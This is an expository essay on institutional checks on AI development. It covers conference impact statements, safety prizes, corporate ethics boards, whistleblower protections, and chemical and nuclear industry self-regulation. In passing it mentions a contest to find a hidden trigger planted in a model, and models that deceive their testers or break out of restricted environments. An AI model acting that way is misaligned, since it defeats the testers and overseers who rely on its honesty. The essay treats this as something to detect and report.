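Authors had reason to be unsure how much their impact statements mattered. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that the conference told authors it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Reviewers could flag papers, and the conference sent those with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that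 the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data. It accepted about 1,900 papers that year, so a careless statement carried little risk.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 of these papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. On average, each statement contained 4.6 uses of words meaning "positive" and 3.6 of words meaning "negative".

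Word counts are a crude measure of thought, since a statement's length doesn't show whether it is honest or evasive. But Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and also found that some authors listed only benefits. They cite a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which most of the 50 researchers had spent less than two hours on their statement.

Some authors wrote much more than the conference asked for. OpenAI wrote the longest statement, at 4,337 words, for its paper on the language model GPT-3. OpenAI had already trained the model, so the requirement came too late to affect the decision to build it.

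In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a responsible research checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. The organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS (2026) still recruits ethics reviewers for flagged papers, but authors whose papers are accepted decide whether to publish the ethics review. Language technology conferences now go further. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that each completed checklist would be printed with its paper, and warned that misleading answers could lead to rejection without a full review. Publication lets outsiders compare an author's answers with the paper, which gives authors more reason to be accurate.

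### The case for asking researchers, and its limits

Prunkl and colleagues argue that researchers are well placed to see what their work could be used for and where it might fail. If they write this down early, other scientists can look for remedies and governments have more time to prepare. Collecting these statements also shows where researchers agree or disagree about a danger.

Authors gain little by writing a thorough statement, because it takes time away from the research, which decides whether the conference accepts the paper. Companies may also want their employees to play down risks that threaten profits or invite lawsuits. Predicting the social effects of a general technique is hard even for specialists, so a confident statement may give readers a false sense of security.

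Prunkl and colleagues also describe an earlier British trial in which nanoscience researchers had to list their projects' risks in their grant applications. Most applicants wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. They later said that they lacked guidance and felt unqualified. Similarly, 14 of the 35 statements at Stanford dealt with matters such as consent and data security, which are the ordinary review board's responsibility. But Stanford's panel could point this out and ask for more before the work began, whereas conference reviewers see a project only after it is finished.

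### When a prize works

Prunkl and colleagues suggest awards for good impact statements, but prizes can also reward research that makes AI safer. A grant pays for work in advance, while a prize pays only for success. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes are useful when nobody can predict who will solve a problem, since otherwise a funder could pay that person to do it. The result must also be easier to check than to produce. A mathematical proof, for example, may take years to find but far less time to verify, while a policy proposal can be harder to evaluate than to come up with.

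An example with invented numbers shows why checking matters. Suppose a prize is worth $1 million. Honest work costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of producing a real solution, which the judges always recognise, so its expected profit is $100,000. A convincing fake costs $10,000. If the judges accept more than 11% of fakes, faking pays better than honest work. A prize of $10 million raises that threshold to about 28%. But if the judges accept more than 30% of fakes, no increase in the prize helps, because each extra dollar adds more to the expected return from faking than from honest work.

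Delaney thinks the best candidates are tools for verifying how data centres use their computing power, such as a device that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. A funder can specify in detail what such a device must do and how much it may cost. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, also has some suitable problems. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in a model and offered $50,000 in prizes for finding it. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is a poor fit as a whole because nobody can yet specify what a solution would look like. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, which a diverse panel of safety researchers would award only if they were highly certain the problem was solved. However, Delaney prefers to reward smaller advances towards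 a solution.

Prizes also discourage cooperation. Competing teams have a reason to hide early results, so several may pay to make the same discovery. Researchers without savings may be unable to compete. Delaney proposes combining prizes with grants, and offering smaller awards for partial results on condition that the winners share those results.

Even a well-designed prize only produces a tool, and developers still have to use it. In the two-developer game, a tool that let a careful developer work as fast as a careless one would remove the reason to be careless. But a device that prevents training slows down whoever installs it, so a developer racing a rival would need some other reason to accept it, such as a law or an agreement that binds both.

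### Whom these incentives reach

Stanford's condition applies only to researchers who seek HAI funding. Bernstein and colleagues answer the objection that ethics review threatens academic freedom by noting that researchers who dislike the review can look for funding elsewhere. But a researcher with a dangerous project can do the same, and frontier developers don't depend on university grants.

Conferences reach further into industry. Ashurst and colleagues found that almost two in five NeurIPS 2020 papers had at least one author with a company affiliation, and 13% had one from Google. However, a company can release a model without submitting a paper about it.

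Supporters can reply that early review shapes researchers as well as projects, and that some of those researchers later work for AI companies. Prunkl and colleagues hope that impact statements could eventually produce a generation of researchers used to thinking about consequences. HAI told the NSF that its review influences researchers' future work, though it gave no data on later projects.

The first-year interviews offer some support. Nearly all of the 16 researchers said the review had made them think more deeply about the implications of their work, and eight said it had raised issues new to them. One medical researcher credited it with starting an active interest in research ethics. But the interviews took place within about a year of the review, with holders of university grants, so they can't show whether the interest lasted or whether anyone took it into a company. To find out, a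 study would have to follow students from reviewed and similar unreviewed projects into their first industry jobs, and compare how often they raised safety concerns and whether their employers acted on them.

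## Ethics staff, boards and promotion inside companies

Researchers who join a company bring their concerns into an organisation that earns money by releasing products. Many companies have written ethical principles and hired people to apply them. Such a programme can change a product only if a principle covers the danger, a reviewer notices that the product breaks it, and someone has both the power to delay the release and a reason to do so when colleagues want to ship.

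A programme can be good at every step and still miss many dangerous products. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work for about 66% of dangerous products. If the last step works only 30% of the time, all four work for about 22%.

### Whether a code changes decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to guide decisions about software. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested its effect on the decisions of 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read a short version of the code and could open the full text. The others read only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical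 standards.

Everyone then considered 11 situations and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during inspections. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly in any situation, among either students or professionals.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, took this to mean that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero". The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured only what a written code adds to a general appeal. The groups were also small, with about 50 people in each. In the situation about a duty to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 59% of those who didn't. Chance could easily produce a gap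 of that size or hide a real one. The participants also weren't under pressure to meet a launch date.

None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software, and the students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to. People may learn more from a memorable disaster than from a principle, though students who follow such news may be more careful to begin with. Either way, people can't learn from a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

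### Product managers and the pressure to ship

A product manager sets a team's priorities and coordinates the people who build the product. Engineers and ethics staff often see product managers as the gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern will delay a release. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers how they saw their role in using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, responsibly. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product-management work, mostly in the US, the UK and Canada.

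The interviewees saw themselves as maintaining standards that their superiors had set. Some, usually in larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics. One said he trusted that his colleagues had approved the tool he was using. If engineers expect the product manager to decide, and the product manager expects someone more senior to decide, a problem that several people have noticed may never reach anyone who takes responsibility for it.

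The rewards were clearer than the responsibilities. An interviewee called Jae in the study said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". On this account, a manager who holds back a product for safety gives up the launch that would have earned a promotion. Jae added that stopping people from shipping and not telling them how to move forward would be a disaster for the company.

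In the survey, 77% said that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsibility looks like, 46% lacked resources or tools, and 37% lacked incentives. The 77% figure needs some caution because 27% of respondents ticked "none" in the same list of challenges, so at least 4% must have ticked both.

About 47% had taken steps to protect private data, and 25% had audited their generative AI tools. Only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. It was the least common practice on the list, though the most likely to uncover a catastrophic capability. About 20% had done nothing on the list.

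Smith and colleagues then compared these practices with conditions at each respondent's workplace, allowing for industry and company size. Committed leaders, ethical principles and a policy on generative AI were each associated with more use of every practice. The largest association was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. They describe this as making the practice 14 times more likely, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 4% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 38% of people with one did, roughly nine times the share.

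That difference is still large and supports company programmes, but it doesn't show that the policies caused the testing, because a company that already cares about safety may both write a policy and pay for tests. Clear incentives were also associated with expensive practices, such as audits and adversarial testing, but had no significant link with protecting privacy or with transparency. A test that needs a team and may delay a launch requires support from someone senior, whereas one person can read a supplier's terms of service without anyone's permission.

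These findings are self-reported, and only about half of those surveyed described their role as product manager. Many worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, and a respondent could qualify just by using generative AI at work. The study therefore shows how ordinary companies handle such tools, but provides little direct evidence about the few that train frontier models. Google funded it, and a large technology company in California helped recruit the interviewees.

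### Reviewers who can only persuade

Full-time ethics staff describe the same pressure. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics workers had little authority or money, so they had to persuade each team separately, and proposals that might have delayed a launch were the least likely to be adopted.

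Companies also rewarded results they could measure, and it is hard to count harms that didn't happen. Frequent reorganisations separated ethics workers from colleagues they had already persuaded. Workers who pressed an objection took a personal risk, which was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get these interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may leave out some of the most serious disputes.

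Companies don't always act when someone finds a danger. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming (adversarial testing of AI systems) or worked closely with it. They found that organisational resistance and inertia made the testing less effective. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience of the work.

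The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working in industry. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many described leaders pushing back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

The same review also found progress. In studies from before 2023, bias testing was often done informally by one motivated employee. Later studies describe specialist jobs, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets, which is the kind of ethics-based reward this approach needs. Staff also got more support when they could point to a law, even one that hadn't yet taken effect.

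Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which could make them more lenient toward industry, though their findings are unflattering. A more serious limitation is that most of the studies they reviewed relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. These studies can show that companies have added procedures, but not that the procedures prevented harm.

A reward for delaying a release is especially hard to design when the danger is rare. Suppose a reviewer delays 100 releases, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. About one of the delays would prevent a catastrophe, but all 100 would look unnecessary because no disaster followed. The company would have to reward the quality of the reviewer's reasoning rather than the results, and keep doing so for years.

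### Google's nine-day council

An outside board might avoid these career pressures, because its members don't depend on the company for promotion. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combined a literature review with a survey of practitioners and ranked governance bodies among the most important motivators of ethical development. That ranking is based on opinion, though, and a board's value depends on its powers.

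On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council in Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who described "ethics bluewashing". The council was to meet four times that year, discuss difficult questions such as facial recognition, and publish a summary. The announcement gave the council no power to stop or delay a product.

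Time reported that within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google employees had petitioned against another. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, because it "can't function as we wanted". The episode shows that Google could dissolve the council the same way it had created it, by announcement, without asking its members or anyone else. It isn't an example of a company silencing advice it disliked, because the dispute was about who sat on the council.

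The employees had more influence than the council. Hagendorff notes that Google had also withdrawn from Project Maven, a military AI programme, after staff protested. Employees who are hard to replace can put pressure on a company, at least when they know about a project and many of them object. They are much less likely to petition over a danger that only a small testing team has seen.

### When reviewers said no

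Internal review sometimes stops or changes a product. Reuters' *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021) described several cases, based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. In 2020 Google's cloud business considered building a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. An internal committee rejected the project after weeks of discussion because the system might have repeated biases about race and gender. Microsoft released software that imitates a person's voice, but only after its reviewers added restrictions, including a check that the speaker had consented.

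These cases suggest that company ethics is more than publicity, because committees with real authority gave up revenue when no law required it. However, the accounts come from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who would naturally choose to report successes. Refusing one lending project also costs a large company very little, whereas holding back its most capable model may mean falling behind a rival. Frontier developers held back releases in 2026, but only after serious incidents had made the danger hard to ignore.

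### Advice, veto and protected reporting

Google's council could offer advice, which works only if executives want to follow it. A veto is stronger because a release can't go ahead until the person or committee holding the veto agrees. Protected reporting gives employees a safe way to warn others, such as a director or a public authority, about a danger.

Of the three, only a veto could stop a catastrophic release directly. It can do so only if it covers the release in question, its holder sees the test results in time, and the company can't overrule or replace the holder first. A safety chief whom the chief executive can dismiss before a launch can, in effect, only give strong advice. Some developers' published safety frameworks give named executives or committees a say over releases, but the company can usually change those rules.

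People can also bypass a veto. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review releases of OpenAI's most advanced models. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. No catastrophe followed, but the board had failed to prevent the use of a model it was supposed to approve first.

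Even a perfect veto over releases wouldn't remove every danger. A model can cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally, and one company's veto doesn't bind its competitors.

### What an employee risks by objecting

Reporting a danger matters most when the people with the veto don't know about it or choose to ignore it. But Hagendorff found that only two of 21 major ethics guidelines mentioned protecting whistleblowers.

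An employee who objects may lose a promotion, a job or a career in a small industry, and the sums involved can be large. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading developers pointed out in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal.

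California's Senate Bill 53 fills part of that gap. Since January 2026, a frontier developer in the state may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

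The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has only the state's general protection for reporting violations of law. The special rules don't cover outside contractors who test models, and they don't protect anyone who goes to the press. A federal bill of May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed nationwide protection for reports of serious dangers, including reports by contractors.

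The European Union's rules cover more people. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors and trainees as well as employees, and lets them go straight to a public authority. It also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But a worker whose company is obeying the AI Act may find it harder to claim protection than a safety tester in California would.

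These laws change the four-step process by making it less risky for employees to speak up, which no prize or code of ethics can do as reliably. But a court may take years to compensate a dismissed employee, and a company can release a model in an afternoon. Senate Bill 53 lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but does not let anyone block a release because of an employee's warning.

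## Self-regulation after disaster in the chemical and nuclear industries

Ethics staff and internal boards depend on the company that employs them, but companies can also police one another through an industry body. Two American programmes of this kind began after disasters. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that run nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, which has since spread to about 60 countries.

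Both industries had learned that one company's accident could hurt every other company in its industry. But a chemical company could neglect its promises for years with few consequences, while a nuclear company that ignored the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also had to deal with a regulator that could close its plant.

### How Responsible Care worked

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation alone.

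The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering everything from emergency planning to worker safety. The codes specified what companies should do but not how much they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required an "ongoing reduction" in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

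Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so. Instead, it offered slow companies help and relied on their executives feeling embarrassed in front of executives from better companies. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, since it limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

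### Why weak performers join

A voluntary programme without inspections is open to adverse selection, which means that it can attract the companies most likely to have accidents. After an accident, a member of Responsible Care could argue that it had followed accepted practice. That argument is most useful to a company that expects accidents.

Suppose membership in a self-regulation program costs $1 million a year and saves a company $20 million in legal and public-relations costs if it has a serious accident. A company with a 1% chance of such an accident each year would save $200,000 a year on average, so it stays out. A company with a 10% chance would save $2 million, so it joins. Unless membership then forces the second company to change, the program's member is more dangerous than the company that stayed out.

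*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two other related problems. One is moral hazard, where a company makes less effort once the label protects it. The other is free riding, where a company doesn't join but still benefits when the industry's reputation improves.

Good companies also have reasons to join. A company as large as Du Pont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may gain from improving that reputation even if others contribute nothing. Weak companies may also join to learn from better ones, as the programme's founders wanted. Data are needed to tell which of these motives prevailed.

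### Whether members polluted less

American law requires manufacturing plants above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the amount they calculated was normal for its size and line of business.

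In 1990, companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large or well known, operated in a more polluting part of the industry, or had dirtier plants than expected. Its members therefore included the companies with the most to lose, as well as those with the most reason to hide poor performance or learn how to improve it.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while members' rate rose by only about 2. The industry as a whole cut these emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a casual observer might easily have credited the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have contributed to the cuts by turning public attention to the companies outside it.

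The evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test was based on little data, because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme hadn't speeded up its members' progress.

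Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joins. They needed something that made joining cheaper for a company but didn't affect pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used local rules on the company's other plants. For example, if local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it has to do some of the required work anyway, but those rules don't require Dow to clean up its plant in Louisiana. The comparison works only if improvements at one plant don't make it much cheaper to improve another, an assumption they checked with statistical tests.

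Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee at member plants rose by 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, cancelling about a year of the industry's usual reductions. The published 2013 study, which used a larger sample, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

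### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a more favourable result for accidents, which are closer to a catastrophe than routine pollution is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* covered 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital. This time the researchers relied on a federal law that already required some companies to cut hazardous air pollutants. The pollution code cost these companies less, so they had a reason to join that was unrelated to accidents.

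The table shows annual accidents per 100 plants. The last two columns are the model's estimates for member plants without and with the programme.

| Type of accident | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members without programme | Members with programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Linked to the codes or to chemical processes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

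Members had more accidents than non-members. According to the model, this is because the companies that joined were more dangerous to begin with. Membership prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, 69% fewer than if these companies had stayed out.

That is the best evidence in favour of self-regulation in the chemical industry, but it is imprecise. The main result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant even at that level. The model's estimates of accident rates without the programme are also inconsistent. It puts the rate of accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes at 6.70 and the rate of all accidents at 4.31, even though the second should include the first. A second method, which compared member plants with similar plants outside the programme, estimated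 that the programme prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the figure of 69% is not reliable.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the different results of their two studies to who benefits and who pays. An accident brings the company lawsuits and higher insurance costs, while preventing one may require little more than senior managers' attention. Responsible Care secured some of that attention by making chief executives sign the reports and answer to their peers. Cutting pollution, by contrast, requires new equipment and mostly benefits the neighbours.

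An AI catastrophe would be sudden and shocking, like an accident, but most of the loss would fall on outsiders, as it does with pollution. If this explanation is right, an industry programme would help most with failures that are expensive for the developer, and less with dangers that are expensive to remove and mainly threaten other people.

### Adding outside inspectors

Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members needed third-party certification of their management systems.

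King, whose research with Lenox had prompted some of the criticism, approved of the direction. He argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check their members. He also thought they needed a source of coercion, such as campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with other chemical companies before and after certification was introduced, using data on 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Because accidents are rare, a study of this size could miss a modest benefit. Certification may also have had little effect because a certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure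 for managing a risk without finding out whether the risk is smaller.

### Inspection by peers in the nuclear industry

Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO teams visit the plants, sometimes with executives from other companies, and examine how people operate them, how managers supervise the operators, and whether staff have learned from mistakes elsewhere. INPO then grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The inspectors present their findings, which the public doesn't see, to the company's chief executive in person.

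A plant with a poor grade gets earlier inspections, extra visits and letters from INPO's president to the chief executive. It may also pay more for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Plants also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down.

The best-known study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the companies' shared fear that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. King and Lenox report that Rees concluded INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He also identified advantages that the chemical industry lacked. INPO dealt with fewer companies, and government regulation limited the competition between them. INPO also had what Rees called a "regulatory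 gorilla in the closet", an agency that could audit the programme and punish companies that took advantage of it.

His conclusion is hard to test. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at once, there are no outsiders to compare the members with. Nuclear plants might have become safer after Three Mile Island without INPO, because the NRC also changed and engineers learned from the accident. Two well-documented cases show in more detail what INPO could and couldn't do.

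### Peach Bottom

INPO's inspections are confidential, but its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became public. Austin (1988), writing for the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent the NRC a private letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, that described those dealings.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors told the chief executive that the plant's performance was declining. They came back a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. The executives were so defensive at the meeting that followed that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. Pate met the chief executive privately in April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate the nuclear reaction. He was concerned that the company hadn't trained them on similar errors at other plants. In October 1986, the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the grade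 to 4.

The regulator, the NRC, was also worried. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for errors by the plant's operators, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately. The plant was still running, although two organisations had by then warned the company repeatedly, one of them for almost two years.

This ended after the NRC's regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that people had seen control room operators asleep on duty (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one reactor in use within 36 hours. The company's own investigators then heard allegations that nearly all the operators had slept or been inattentive at some time. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate's chronology records concerns about attitudes and supervision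 before the shutdown, but nothing about sleeping operators. INPO had understood the management problems but apparently missed their most alarming result.

The shutdown gave INPO's advice more weight, though not immediately. The company's first recovery plan, in August 1987, blamed bad operators at one plant. Pate told a committee of the company's directors that the underlying causes were at headquarters and that any improvement was unlikely to last. The NRC rejected the company's explanation at a public meeting in September, and its chairman, Lando Zech, told the executives that the plant wouldn't restart soon, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. INPO inspected again that month and returned the grade to 5. When INPO's team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were still telling him about problems when he had just reorganised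 the company.

Pate's letter to the directors followed in January 1988. By the end of that month, Philadelphia Electric Company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear division and was looking for an outsider to lead it. The company accepted that senior management was responsible, and in February it issued its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). Zech (1988) confirmed in May that the NRC would decide which corrections the company had to complete, and that the company needed substantial changes at every level. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, more than two years after closing it. NRC staff now believed the company had dealt with the causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

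INPO had been criticising the company's management since 1984, but its confidential grades and private meetings hadn't been enough by themselves. The company made large changes only when it couldn't run the plant without making them. INPO still contributed a diagnosis, which the NRC shared and the company resisted, and it bypassed the executives to give that diagnosis to the directors.

### Davis-Besse

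In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. The high-pressure water was held in only by a thin stainless-steel lining that wasn't designed for that purpose. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water.

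The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. Plants had reported corrosion from such leaks for more than 30 years, and a French reactor had shown this type of nozzle cracking in 1991. In 1993, American plant owners studied the risk to the lid and decided, with the NRC's agreement, that routine inspections would find a leak long before it caused serious damage.

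That confidence was misplaced. Tests indicated that leaking acid could remove about four inches of steel a year, though few people at the NRC knew of the results. At that rate, a leak could penetrate the lid at Davis-Besse in about 20 months, less than the two years between the plant's last two refuelling shutdowns. The leak could also be too small for the plant's instruments to measure. NRC inspectors found that staff had missed signs of the damage several times over a period of years.

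The NRC came close to acting in time. After severe cracks turned up at another plant in 2001, it asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February. The NRC chose not to use the power that had forced change at Peach Bottom because it didn't know how bad the damage was.

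INPO investigated afterwards and concluded that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety. Its confidential report warned that the problem might extend to other plants, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002), and the public learned of this only because somebody leaked the report to the New York Times. After more than 20 years of peer inspections, the system could still fail at an individual plant under pressure to keep producing. The NRC also examined its own failures through a task force, which made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC managers endorsed all but two.

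### What could carry over to AI

INPO's inspectors know a lot about how reactors fail, because the designs change slowly and the same parts wear out in the same ways. They can compare a valve or a training course with hundreds of others. People who inspect a frontier AI model don't yet have a comparable list of failures to look for, and a developer may replace the model within months. At Peach Bottom, more than four years passed between INPO's first clear warning and the restart under better management. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time, and a grade for any one of them would soon mean little, so inspectors would have to judge how the developer makes decisions.

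INPO's practice of learning from other companies' small errors would be easier to copy. The mishandled control rods at Peach Bottom did no serious harm, but similar errors had happened elsewhere, and operators could have trained on those cases. AI developers could tell each other when a model deceives its testers or breaks out of a restricted environment. However, the company running Davis-Besse had decades of such reports and still misjudged the danger. Sharing incident reports helps only if someone has to check whether each company has acted on them.

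Peer visits would be more awkward for AI developers than for nuclear utilities. In the 1980s, two utilities in different regions of the United States had little reason to hide their methods from each other, since they mostly served separate customers. Engineers visiting a rival AI developer could learn things worth billions of dollars. Proposals for an AI industry standards body have to address this problem. A permanent staff of inspectors who don't work for any developer would reduce it.

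A shared reputation might give AI developers a reason to cooperate. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how much one chemical company's accident harmed the others. The harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the companies created a body to regulate themselves. This gives companies a good reason to found such a body, but it doesn't guarantee safety. King and Lenox observe that fishermen who protect a shared stock of fish must leave fish in the sea, whereas a trade association that protects a shared reputation can concentrate on what people think. During the years when accidents did less harm to other chemical companies, the evidence about pollution suggests that the body's programme had done little to make its members cleaner.

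Another difficulty is that both industries created their programmes only after a disaster. Nash notes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people already distrust or consider unsafe. AI developers can act earlier if smaller incidents frighten them enough, but a programme created after an AI equivalent of Bhopal would come too late to protect the victims of that disaster.

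An AI programme would have the advantage of watching only a handful of frontier developers, compared with the 130 to 160 chemical producers in Responsible Care in the 1990s. Each developer would also suffer from a scandal at any of the others. But AI developers compete much harder than the nuclear utilities did. A utility lost money when it closed a reactor, but its customers couldn't easily switch to a rival. AI customers can switch more easily, so private criticism from a developer's peers would have to overcome a stronger motive to carry on than INPO faced at Peach Bottom.

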